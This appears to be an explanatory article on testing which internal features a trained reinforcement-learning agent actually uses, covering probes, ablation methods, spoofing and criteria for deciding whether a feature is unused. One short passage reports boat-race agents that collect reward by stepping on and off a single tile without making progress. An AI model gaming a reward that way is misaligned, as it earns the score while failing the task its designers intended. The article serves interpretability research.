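# Testing which internal features a trained reinforcement-learning agent uses

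## What is the difference between a feature an agent contains and one it uses?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Such agents play chess and video games, solve mazes, and control robots. In most modern agents, a neural network picks the actions. By the end of training, the network contains a lot of information about the agent's surroundings and recent past, but only part of that information affects what the agent does. To find out which part, researchers remove or alter pieces of the network and check whether the agent still behaves as before.

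The rule that turns what the agent observes into a choice of action is its *policy*. In each situation the policy gives every available action a probability, and these probabilities together are the *action distribution*: 0.7 for "left" and 0.3 for "right", say. Researchers usually score an agent by its *return*, the total reward it collects in one episode (one run of the task from start to finish). Later rewards often count for less, in which case the return is

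$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

A policy network consists of many small units in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a simple function to it, and outputs one number, its *activation* on that input. A *feature* is any unit, or any group or combination of units, whose values vary with something in the input or the history. Training sets the weights. The experiments that separate used features from unused ones start after training and keep the weights fixed, so activations still change with the observations but the agent learns nothing new. For example, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, damaged a small network that played the arcade game Space Invaders, then tested how it played with its connection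 weights unchanged and no relearning.

### A toy agent with four units

An invented agent, small enough to check by hand, makes the distinction concrete. Its goal lies to the left or to the right, each equally likely, and it must pick a direction. Four units feed the decision. The log-odds of going right (the logarithm of the probability of "right" divided by the probability of "left") are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{left})} = 2a + 2b + 0c + d - 5.$$

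| Unit | Its value | What one can read from it | What it adds to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | +1 if the goal is right, −1 if left | the goal's side, perfectly | +2 or −2 |
| b | +1 if the goal is right, −1 if left | the goal's side, perfectly | +2 or −2 |
| c | +1 or −1, depending on the wall's colour | the wall's colour, perfectly | 0 |
| d | always 5 | nothing | 5, which cancels the −5 |

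When the goal is on the right, the log-odds of going right are 2 + 2 + 0 + 5 − 5 = 4, so the agent goes right with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.982. When the goal is on the left, the log-odds are −4, so the agent correctly goes left with the same probability.

Unit c is the clearest case of a feature that the agent contains but does not use. The wall's colour can be read from c's activation without error, but flipping c from +1 to −1 while holding everything else fixed does not change the log-odds, because c's weight is zero. Someone who only observed the agent could easily conclude that it uses c. If the wall happened to be red whenever the goal was on the right in some batch of episodes, c would predict the agent's choices almost perfectly.

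Units a and b have the same value in every situation, so you can read the goal's side from either one, but reading them cannot show which one the agent depends on. It depends on both, though if one stopped contributing, the other would still push the log-odds to +2 or −2, whichever matches the goal's side.

By the definition above, d hardly counts as a feature, since it never varies and so carries no information about the current episode. But the agent still needs it: if d were 0 instead of 5, the log-odds with the goal on the right would be −1, and the agent would walk away from the goal nearly three times in four. So a part can matter to behaviour while carrying no information, and seeing the agent fail without d doesn't show what information the agent has about its situation.

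We can see all of this from the formula. In a real policy, a unit's activation passes through further layers and mixes with thousands of others, so there is no single coefficient to check for a zero.

### What probes measure

The usual first step with a real network is to train a *probe*, a small model that reads a quantity from activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. A researcher runs an already trained model on a set of inputs, stores the activations of one layer, and trains the probe to predict a property of the input from those activations. If the probe does well, the layer encodes the property. However, Belinkov points out that this procedure leaves out the task the original model was trained to do. The probe receives activations and labels, but not the original model's output.

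If we scramble every weight above the layer under study, a trained agent will act at random or worse. But on the same stored observations, the probe's accuracy will be exactly what it was before, because nothing below the scrambled weights has changed. Since the probe's accuracy is the same for a competent agent and a broken one, it cannot show which information the competent agent uses to choose its actions.

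Probe accuracy can be misleading even as evidence that a network encodes a property. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes recovered a good deal of information from networks with random weights. A powerful probe may also memorise its training examples. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed training the same probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. If the difference is small, the probe's own capacity may explain the result. This check improves the evidence that a property is encoded, but it does not test whether the agent uses that property.

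When a trained network holds information it doesn't use, the reason is often that the information was in the input and nothing removed it. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* gives the example of the retina, which has information about the whole visual scene. A good enough decoder could probably classify images from retinal recordings, even though classifying images is not the retina's function. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) similarly found that language networks encoded linguistic properties their task did not require. As Belinkov describes the test, every training example had the same value of the property, so the property could not help with the task, but probes could still learn to read it.

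*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example that resembles unit c but is more misleading. A network receives three numbers, i, j and k, and outputs their sum. One hidden unit equals i + j, a second equals i + j + k, and a third equals k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the second unit affects the output. A probe would still find i + j in the first unit and k in the third, both perfectly, and a researcher might naturally but wrongly conclude that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third.

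Someone chose those weights to illustrate the point. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) gave the best-known demonstration in an ordinary trained network in *Amnesic Probing*. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on from the activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common answer, then ran the rest of the model on the edited activations.

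Elazar and colleagues found that probes could read a word's fine-grained part of speech with 89.5% accuracy, and whether a word begins a phrase with 85.1% accuracy (always guessing the more common answer would give 59.3%). Deleting part-of-speech information cut the model's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Deleting information about phrase beginnings changed it only from 94.0% to 94.2%, and barely changed the model's distribution over words. The first deletion removed 585 directions and the second only 36, so they also deleted equal numbers of random directions. Deleting 585 random directions lowered accuracy to 56.5%, so the number of directions explains a good part of the damage, but far from all of it. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with how much deletion harmed the model.

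They also suggest that the model may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer need them at the point of the cut. This seems right as a general caution, because "unused" always means unused from some point in the network onward. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, also notes that a probe can pick up information left over from earlier processing. It warns too that if behaviour survives a deletion, the network may hold the same information elsewhere, as the toy agent does with a and b.

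Networks that solve puzzles show the same gap between the features they contain and the features they use. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a recurrent network (one that carries an internal state from step to step) on Sudoku, mazes and abstract visual puzzles. Linear probes could read many of the task's variables from the internal state, but ablating the directions the probes found had about the same effect as ablating random directions.

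In reinforcement learning, the results in Allchin's *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) are more mixed. Allchin's agents see a stream of symbols and choose about half of them; the rest are random. Each symbol updates a hidden machine with a handful of states, and the agent earns a reward only if the machine finishes in an accepting state. In one task the stream has to end in 101, so the hidden state tracks how much of that ending has appeared so far. Probes could decode this state well, although the agents played clearly below the best possible level. Allchin then edited the activations along the probe's direction, as if the machine were in a different state, and checked whether the agent's preferred action changed to the one that the new state called for. Across five agents that differed only in their random seed, the action changed this way in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to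 7% for random edits of the same size. Three of the agents were more sensitive to the state edit than to a random one, and two were not.

The test measures sensitivity to one particular edit, and an agent could depend on the state in a form that this edit misses. Allchin is therefore sensible not to conclude that two of the five agents ignore the state. The test does show that the agents differ, which the probe alone could not have shown. In seven other agents, which Allchin had trained with an extra objective of predicting the hidden state, the edit had the predicted effect in 32% to 68% of cases, against 0% to 21% for random edits.

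### From brain lesions to ablated networks

Neuroscientists faced this problem first. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue that what they call the "decoder's dictum" is false. This is the inference that if information can be decoded from a pattern of brain activity, the pattern probably represents that information. The standard remedy is to interfere with the brain activity. *Methods matter*, a primer on such techniques in animals, describes how researchers typically first find brain activity that changes along with a behaviour, then disrupt the region to see whether the behaviour suffers.

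Researchers disrupted brain regions long before they recorded from them. *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* (Verma and Kumar, 2022) traces the practice back to the French physician Pierre Flourens, who removed parts of animals' brains in the nineteenth century and found that animals without a cerebellum lost their balance and coordination. Paul Broca later examined a patient who understood speech but could say almost nothing except "tan". After the patient died, Broca found damage in the left frontal lobe and concluded that it had caused the loss of speech.

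The anatomist Franz Joseph Gall raised two early objections, according to *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum*. He asked how Flourens could remove one part of a brain without disturbing its neighbours, and he denied that the loss of a function after an injury shows that the injured part alone was responsible for it. Experimenters can avoid the first problem in an artificial network, where they can change exactly one unit, rerun the same episode, and then restore the unit. The second objection applies to networks as much as to brains.

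*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) describes how Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice deliberately damaged small artificial networks in 1991 and reproduced errors like those of deep dyslexia, the reading disorder the networks were built to model. In research on the internals of networks, the counterpart of a lesion is called *ablation*, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes. Ablation replaces a feature's value so that it no longer carries information about the current input. The simplest of several methods is to set the value to zero.

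In *How Do You Act?* (2020), Meyes, Schneider and Meisen applied ablation to reinforcement-learning agents. They knew of no earlier work that had used it to make such agents' learned representations interpretable. They trained agents on three classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and recorded every unit's activation, every action and the return over an episode. Then they clamped groups of units to zero, ran the agents again and compared the recordings.

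### Two experiments with one name

The "ablation study" found in most machine-learning papers is usually a different experiment from testing which internal features a trained agent uses. Allen Newell introduced the word "ablation" to artificial intelligence in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition, for removing parts that engineers had designed but whose contribution to the whole system was unclear. The word is still used this way. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists typical cases: removing a safety layer, turning off reward rescaling, and replacing one method of estimating an action's advantage with another. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (Lillian, Meyes and Meisen, 2018) contrasts this practice with neuroscience, remarking that ablation studies of networks mostly alter the network's structure or implementation.

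In a study of this sort, the researcher normally trains the altered system from the beginning, so it has all of training to adapt to the alteration. *Insect-inspired Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Active Flow Control* (2026), for example, trained seven altered versions of a policy, ten times each with the same training settings, and compared them with the full design to find out which parts of the design matter. One version scrambled which inputs went to which of four specialist controllers.

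The two experiments can give different results for the same unit. If someone deletes unit a from the toy agent's design and trains a new agent from scratch, training can give b a weight of 4 instead of 2. The log-odds then return to +4 and −4, and the new agent chooses correctly with probability 0.982, just like the old one. This correctly shows that the design can do without a. However, setting a to zero in the original agent shrinks its log-odds to +2 and −2 and lowers its probability of choosing correctly to 0.881, which shows that the original agent does use a.

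Something can also matter to an agent's learning without being a feature the agent contains. Rescaling the rewards may determine whether an agent learns anything, but it happens only during training, so the finished policy has no part that one could ablate to test it. Elazar and colleagues had this difference between training and the finished model in mind when they chose how to delete information from BERT. They rejected one established technique because it would have required retraining the part of the model that produces the activations, and they wanted to study the original model's behaviour.

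## How is a feature removed, and what takes its place?

After an ablation, the layers that normally receive the feature still need a number in its place for the network to produce an action. The experimenter has to choose a replacement, and two reasonable choices can give quite different results for the same feature of the same agent.

Let $x$ be the agent's input at one step, $F(x)$ the feature's normal value, and $\pi(x)$ the agent's action distribution. To ablate the feature, the experimenter runs the network up to the feature, replaces $F(x)$ with another value $v$, and lets the later layers compute the resulting action distribution, $\pi_v(x)$. The weights, the input and every activation that doesn't depend on the feature stay the same.

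### Zero, mean, resampled and noisy values

Zero ablation sets $v = 0$. Fakhar and Hilgetag did this to units in their Space Invaders player by setting each unit's outgoing connections to zero. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) points out that zeroing a component is the same as deleting it when a network's components add their outputs to a running total, as they do in most language models.

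Setting a feature to zero often removes too much. A feature's value is the sum of its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Only the deviation can carry information about the current input, since the average is always the same, but zero ablation removes both. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of language models, uses this split to explain why zero and mean ablation can disagree.

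Mean ablation removes only the deviation. It sets

$$v = \mathbb{E}[F(X')]$$

where $X'$ is an input picked at random from some reference set. The feature's average contribution survives, but its variation doesn't, and the average may be a value that the feature never takes. Suppose an alarm unit outputs 10 on one step in ten and 0 otherwise, and a later unit makes the agent retreat whenever the alarm is above 0.5. The alarm's mean is 1, so a mean-ablated agent retreats on every step. Zero would have been the better choice here.

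Resample ablation avoids impossible values by taking the replacement from another input:

$$v = F(X'), \quad X' \text{ independent of } x$$

Over many inputs the replacement has the same mean, spread and shape as the feature itself, so this method preserves the feature's own distribution of values. Whether the agent's distribution over *actions* also survives is what the experiment is meant to find out. Resampling breaks the feature's link to the current input, and with it the feature's correlation with every other feature that responds to that input. If the experimenter resamples several features at once, taking all the values from the same $X'$ keeps their correlations with each other, while separate draws break those too. (Some experimenters draw $X'$ only from inputs that share a hypothesised content with $x$, which is a different test.)

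A gentler method is to add noise to the feature, replacing its true value $F(x)$ with $v = F(x) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is usually drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The noisy value still carries some information about the input, and it carries more when the noise is small. So if the agent's behaviour doesn't change under weak noise, the agent may still depend on the feature.

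The toy agent shows how much the results of these methods can differ. Its log-odds are 2a + 2b + 0c + d − 5, where units a and b both give the goal's side as +1 or −1, and d is always 5. The table gives the share of correct choices, averaged over goals on the left and right.

| Replacement | For unit b | For unit d |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact agent) | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Zero | 0.881 | 0.634 |
| Mean | 0.881 | 0.982 |
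| Resampled value | 0.741 | 0.982 |
| Normal value plus noise with standard deviation 1 | 0.932 | 0.972 |

Setting b to zero makes the decision depend only on a and gives 0.881, the same as setting a to zero. The mean of b is also zero, because the two sides are equally likely, so mean ablation gives the same result.

Resampling b lowers accuracy more. Half the time, the random draw matches the current episode, so nothing changes and the agent chooses correctly with probability 0.982. The other half of the time, b has the wrong sign and cancels a exactly, so the log-odds are 0 and the agent chooses correctly with probability 0.5. Average accuracy is therefore 0.741.

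With d set to zero, the agent chooses correctly only 26.9% of the time when the goal is on the right. When the goal is on the left, the log-odds fall from −4 to −9, and the agent almost always chooses correctly. Its average accuracy is about 63.4%. The drop in accuracy is the largest in the table, even though d is the only unit that carries no information. Resampling d changes nothing because every draw is 5.

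### Deletion and spoofing

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) provides useful terms for what went wrong with d. A replacement can hurt performance by *deletion*, when later layers lose information they would have used. It can also hurt by *spoofing*, when the replacement adds information of its own. Spoofing may make the network process $x$ as if it were some other input $x'$, or it may create a conflict between the new value and the features the experimenter left alone. In the second case, later layers receive a combination that never arose in training and respond to it arbitrarily.

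Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs, two labels, and one component that determines its output. If the component's information disappeared, the sensible output would be 50% for each label. If the experimenter instead copies in the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label with complete confidence. Li and Janson measure the damage by KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero only when they are the same. The divergence from the original output is log 2, about 0.69, for the 50% answer and infinite for the confidently wrong one. Both interventions remove all of the component's information about the true input, so the extra damage comes entirely from spoofing.

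In the toy agent, zeroing d deletes no information, so its only effect is spoofing. Resampling b deletes the information b carries, and half the time it also gives a and b opposite signs, which never happens in the intact agent.

Li and Janson's remedy, *optimal ablation*, is to search for the constant that does the least harm. Translated to a policy, it is

$$v^* = \arg\min_v \; g(v), \qquad g(v) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi_v(X), \pi(X))\big]$$

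where $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss, such as the KL divergence, that measures how far the ablated agent's action distribution is from the intact agent's. So $g(v)$ is the average loss when the experimenter sets the feature to the same $v$ on every input.

No other method that removes all information about the input can have a smaller loss. Removing all information means that the replacement is statistically independent of the input, so it is either a constant or a random draw. If it is random, its expected loss is the average of $g(v)$ over the values drawn, which cannot be lower than the minimum of $g$, $g(v^*)$. This result covers zero, mean and resample ablation, but not added noise, because $F(x) + \varepsilon$ still depends on $x$.

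For unit b, the best constant is 0, by symmetry, and it gives a KL divergence loss of 0.073. Setting b to +1 in every episode raises the loss to 0.302, because it does harm when the goal is on the left, and setting it to −1 gives the same loss. Resampling picks +1 or −1 at random, so its loss is also 0.302. By Li and Janson's reasoning, the extra 0.229 is all spoofing, since a constant 0 carries no more information about the input than a resampled value and does less harm. For d, the best constant is 5, which gives a loss of zero.

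There is no general formula for $v^*$, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean. When everything after the feature is linear and the loss is squared error, the mean is the best constant. The more nonlinear the later layers are, the worse the mean can be, as with the alarm unit.

Optimal ablation has limits, several of which Li and Janson acknowledge. If a feature normally carries exact information, there may be no value that means "unknown", and every constant will spoof to some degree. The search may also find a value that makes the network solve the task by a route it didn't use before. Li and Janson think a model is unlikely to have many dormant routes for a complex task, because the redundancy would waste capacity. For an agent, $v^*$ is the constant that works best on average over a chosen set of situations, typically those the intact agent visits. The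 ablated agent may reach other situations, where $v^*$ is no longer the best constant.

One could also train the network from the start with dropout, which switches off random units during training, so that the network learns to treat zero as "no information". Zero ablation then accurately measures the effect of deletion. But Li and Janson note that this changes the network under study and encourages it to spread the same computation over many units, which makes it harder to say what any one unit does.

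### How common are unfamiliar activations?

Li and Janson observe that changing one unit and leaving the rest of its layer alone nearly always gives a combination of values that the network would not produce by itself, because a unit's value can usually be worked out almost exactly from the others. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) makes a related point geometrically. Suppose a network's natural activations, as pairs of numbers, all lie on a circle of radius 1. Taking the horizontal coordinate from (1, 0) and the vertical one from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is off the circle. The paper proves that for most curved shapes, making every possible replacement of this kind will produce some points off the shape. It also measures the divergence from natural activations in practice for three popular kinds of intervention.

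An unfamiliar combination is not necessarily a harmful one. If the later layers respond to the new value just as they would have responded to the old one, no spoofing has taken place. The hard part is to tell the harmless cases from the misleading ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (networks that score a language model's answers during its training), tries to do so automatically. It records a component's normal activations, fits a multivariate normal distribution to them, and measures how far a replacement value $v$ lies from the centre:

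$$D = \sqrt{(v-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. By default it flags anything with $D$ above 2. It then labels a flagged replacement harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference in score, and "pernicious" otherwise.

I would not rely on either threshold. A cutoff of 2 is reasonable for a single number, but an ordinary activation vector of 100 numbers has a $D$ of about 10. A feature that the network really uses would also be expected to have a large effect, so the size of an effect cannot show that it is spurious. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) uses a more convincing method, which adds pathways to a real model that have no effect on the benchmark prompts. The model's natural computation is unchanged, so the experimenters know which interventions are misleading and can use them to score detection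 methods. The paper's review of earlier work also mentions an unsettled dispute over how often, in practice, an intervention succeeds only by activating a dormant pathway.

### Lesions of adjustable strength

Another way to limit the disturbance is to damage the feature only slightly, as Keinan, Meilijson and Ruppin did in 2003 with *informational lesioning*. They studied evolved agents, whose small neural controllers come from simulated mutation and selection. They built on an existing analysis that damages many combinations of neurons, records how well the agent performs each time, and gives each neuron a contribution value. The analysis picks the values that best predict performance under untested combinations. Earlier work had found that both the contribution values and the accuracy of the predictions depended strongly on how the experimenter disrupted the neurons.

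Informational lesioning treats the damage as a noisy channel, which sometimes corrupts the signal passing through it. The experimenter can set the corruption anywhere from large to arbitrarily small. In a simple version for the toy agent, the channel transmits b's true value with probability $1 - \lambda$ and otherwise transmits a random draw from b's usual values. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives resample ablation, which lowers the agent's accuracy by 24.1 percentage points. At $\lambda = 0.1$, accuracy falls by 2.4 points, to 95.8%.

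Lower levels of damage made the predictions for unseen lesions more accurate, probably because weak noise rarely corrupts two neurons at the same moment, so their separate effects come closer to adding up. Very small lesions could also reveal a neuron's long-term effects on how the controller functions. As the damage decreased, the contribution values tended towards fixed limits, which the three researchers took to reflect each neuron's importance in the intact agent. This last finding is the most relevant to spoofing, because a full-strength lesion measures how a badly disturbed network behaves, while the limit describes the network close to its normal operation. However, tiny lesions have tiny effects on performance, which take more episodes to measure.

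### Replacing a feature over time

An agent acts many times in an episode, so the experimenter must also decide how often to draw a new replacement value. In *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin drew one at every step. Their evolved agents lived on a grid and had to stand still on a piece of food for an exact number of steps before they could eat it. To lesion a neuron, they randomised when it fired but kept its average firing rate. A neuron that fires on every third step would then fire on a random third of the steps. This preserves the neuron's distribution of values at any single step but removes its timing, which may be all that matters in a counting task.

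Drawing the replacement once per episode, rather than at every step, keeps it fixed throughout the episode, which can change the agent's return considerably. Suppose the toy agent makes its choice ten times in a row with the goal always on the same side, and earns a reward only if at least nine moves are correct. Intact, it succeeds in 99% of episodes. Resampling b lowers the average accuracy per move to 0.741, whether the experimenter does it at every step or once per episode, but the success rates differ. With resampling at every step, the agent succeeds in 22% of episodes. With resampling once per episode, it succeeds in 50%, because the draw is right in half the episodes, where the agent nearly always succeeds, and wrong in the other half, where it nearly always fails.

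When a feature is replaced with its mean, the experimenter can use one mean for the whole episode or a separate mean for each step. Separate means preserve information about how much time has passed. Li and Janson had a similar problem with text when they computed a mean for each position in a prompt. Only the longest prompt reached the last position, so the mean there came from that prompt alone and identified it. They solved this by pooling all the positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. Episodes of different lengths would need similar treatment.

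A recurrent agent's internal state usually follows a rule of the form $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$, where $o_t$ is the current observation, and the policy takes $h_t$ as input. To remove the agent's memory, one should replace the $h_{t-1}$ that enters this rule. Replacing $h_t$ would also remove the current observation, so the agent would fail whether or not it used its memory.

*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) tested memory in simulated robot arms that had to reach a target seen through a camera. The experimenters held the recurrent state constant throughout the episode at its average over normal operation. They used the average rather than zero because a network may have learned to rely on a constant offset from its recurrent state without using any memory, as with unit d. The ablation had only a slight effect on agents trained with fixed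 visuals, but a significant effect on agents trained with colours and textures that changed at every step.

*Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) tested agents that move simulated bodies of various shapes. Their hidden states were set to zero for the first 100 steps of each episode. The agents performed weakly during those steps, then recovered their original reward per step once the state was allowed to develop, which shows that they could rebuild a useful state mid-episode. The paper also concludes that the hidden states encode crucial information. This may well be true, but a missing constant offset could produce the same weak start. Only a run with the average state in place of zeros would distinguish these explanations.

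Resetting the state occasionally is milder than clamping it, because the agent can gather information again after each reset. Resetting sometimes improves performance. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026), one recurrent agent attempted the same maze repeatedly, and its performance declined until it was worse than that of a version without memory. When the experimenters wiped its memory at every attempt, the decline did not appear. The carried state therefore made the agent perform worse, though the experiment did not identify what in the state was responsible.

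### Do conclusions survive a change of method?

Most recent comparisons of what to put in a removed feature's place used language models, and a few used reward models. They suggest that the choice of replacement often preserves the broad pattern of effects but changes their size, sometimes enormously.

Zero and mean ablation agreed most closely in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), which removed five attention heads (components that move information between words) from the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Performance on school mathematics problems fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, while removing five random heads reduced it by 6.0%. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the same component of GPT-2 small ranked first for recalling facts whether it was replaced with zeros, means or values from other inputs, though the size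 of its measured effects depended on the method. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its main analysis with three methods. Even with zeros, removing the neurons tied to one domain lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points on that domain's tasks and by under 1 point on other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, repeated their zero-ablation experiments with means and reached the same conclusions.

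Li and Janson compared the methods across all 156 attention heads and processing blocks of GPT-2 small, on a task of completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation, so most of the loss that the usual methods measured on this task came from spoofing. The usual methods were more reliable for ranking the components. As a reference, they used values from a copy of the sentence with different names, which disturbs little else. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for both resampling and the mean, and 0.59 for zero.

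The choice of replacement value can decide which components count as used. García-Carrasco and colleagues worked through GPT-2 small from the last layer to the first and permanently removed each component whose ablation barely changed the output on an acronym task. When they replaced component outputs with their means, they could remove all but two of the attention heads and keep 100% accuracy, which left a model 33% smaller. When they used zeros instead, accuracy collapsed once the model had shrunk by more than about 20%. They attribute the difference to later layers receiving unfamiliar values.

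Two papers still preferred zero ablation to mean ablation. In *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation barely separated the heads of interest from a comparison group, since removing either group lowered performance from about 60 to about 50. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, found that the results of mean ablation varied much more across reward models than those of zero ablation. These practical reasons do not make zero ablation a better measure of the information a component supplies. *Thinking Sparks!* therefore treats a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads, as tested by switching them off completely.

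There is less evidence for agents that act in an environment, and it is less reassuring. Informational lesioning was developed because results in evolved agents depended strongly on the lesioning method. An early wrong action also changes every later observation, so spoofing at one step can affect the rest of the episode.

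## When can a feature be judged unused?

Once the experimenter has chosen a replacement value, there are two action distributions for every situation $x$, $\pi(x)$ from the intact agent and $\pi_v(x)$ from the ablated one. These are rarely identical, so whether the feature counts as unused depends on how the experimenter compares them, and several reasonable comparisons lead to different conclusions.

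### Four criteria

The strictest criterion is that the action distribution stays the same in every situation the intact agent can reach:

$$\pi_v(x) = \pi(x) \quad \text{for every reachable } x.$$

If the replacement is random, this must hold for every value the replacement can take. For a recurrent agent, a situation includes the whole history of observations, because the internal state depends on that history.

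A looser criterion is that the two distributions differ little on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim d}\big[D(\pi(x), \pi_v(x))\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $d$ describes how often the intact agent visits each situation, $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance, and $D$ is usually one of two measures. Total variation distance is half the summed absolute difference between the probabilities, and KL divergence is an average log-ratio:

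$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

An experimenter can also ignore the exact probabilities and check only that the most probable action is the same in every reachable situation. Or they can ignore actions and check only that the expected return is the same.

In the toy agent, setting unit b to zero lowers the probability of the correct direction by 0.101, which is also the total variation distance. The KL divergence is 0.073 nats. If the agent earns a reward for each correct choice, its return falls by about a tenth. The most probable action doesn't change, so b would count as unused if that were the only criterion.

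The table shows which criteria guarantee which others.

| If this holds | Same distribution everywhere | Small average difference | Same top action everywhere | Same return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution everywhere | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Small average difference | no | – | no | no |
| Same top action everywhere | no | no | – | only if the agent always takes its top action |
| Same return | no | no | no | – |

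If the original and ablated agents start in the same situations and choose actions with the same probabilities, they also reach each later situation with the same probabilities, through to the end of the episode. The ablated agent therefore stays within the situations where the experimenter compared the two.

A small average difference guarantees much less. If the intact agent goes left with probability 0.51 and the ablated agent with probability 0.49, the total variation distance is only 0.02, but the top action has changed. The average can also hide a rare disaster. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and contains one fork, where a wrong turn forfeits the whole reward. If the intact agent always turns the right way and the ablated agent always turns the wrong way, but they agree everywhere else, the average total variation distance is 0.001 and the return falls to zero. (There is a bound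 on how much return a given change in actions can cost, but it loosens as episodes get longer.)

An agent's top action can stay the same even when its probability falls a lot, such as from 0.99 to 0.51. This doesn't matter if the agent always takes its top action, but it matters a lot if the agent samples its actions. When the toy agent samples, setting b to zero increases the share of episodes in which it goes the wrong way from 1.8% to 11.9%.

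Ablating a feature can leave an agent's return unchanged even when it changes the agent's actions. Suppose two buttons open the same door, and the intact agent always presses the left one while the ablated agent always presses the right one. Their returns are equal, but the total variation distance between their action distributions is 1, the maximum, and the KL divergence is infinite. The feature determines which button the agent presses. An experimenter who doesn't care about such differences can add the probabilities of actions with identical effects before comparing the distributions.

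Trained agents can change their behaviour a lot while earning a similar return. In *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) changed the weights of trained policies in small steps, increasing the KL divergence from the original actions while holding an estimate of the return steady. One agent was an artificial fly that had to find the source of an odour. The original surged upwind into the plume and swept from side to side when it lost the scent. The altered version moved to the plume's edge and followed it smoothly, and it earned a comparable return.

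Huang and colleagues also used a boat-race game that pays 3 points each time the agent enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. They trained ten agents to make progress around the track, then altered the agents while keeping their scores the same. Three of the ten ended up stepping on and off a single tile, making no net progress. These experiments changed weights instead of ablating features, but they show how much an agent's behaviour can change while its score stays the same.

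### Total variation or KL divergence?

A small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance, because

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

A small total variation distance does not guarantee a small KL divergence. If the intact agent takes one action 1% of the time and a second action the other 99%, and the ablated agent always takes the second, the total variation distance is 0.01, but the KL divergence from the intact agent to the ablated one is infinite.

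KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose the intact agent never steps off a cliff and the ablated agent does so 1% of the time. The divergence is 0.01 nats with the intact distribution first, as is usual, but infinite with the order reversed. The usual order therefore heavily penalises the loss of an old action but barely penalises the addition of a new one, which may be the more dangerous change for an agent. Total variation penalises both changes equally.

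Experimenters who only sample situations cannot establish that two distributions agree in all of them, whichever measure they use. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, come closer for image classifiers by using a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property over a continuous range of inputs. They join the original network and a cut-down copy into one network with a shared input, then have the verifier bound the difference between the two outputs for every image within a small distance of a test image. In a second version, the proof covers every set of values that the removed parts could take on inputs in that range. When they selected cut-down networks by sampling instead, tiny changes to the input could break the agreement. For a policy, such a proof would cover all observations close to the recorded ones, but the agent may also reach situations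 unlike any of them.

### Removable by any amount, in any combination

All four criteria apply to one removal at a time, so an experimenter who wants to call many parts unused must also consider how the removals combine. The constant −5 in the toy agent's formula, which unit d cancels, can be treated as a fifth part, e. Removing d and e together changes nothing, but removing d alone gives an average KL divergence of 0.64 nats. It isn't obvious whether to call d and e used.

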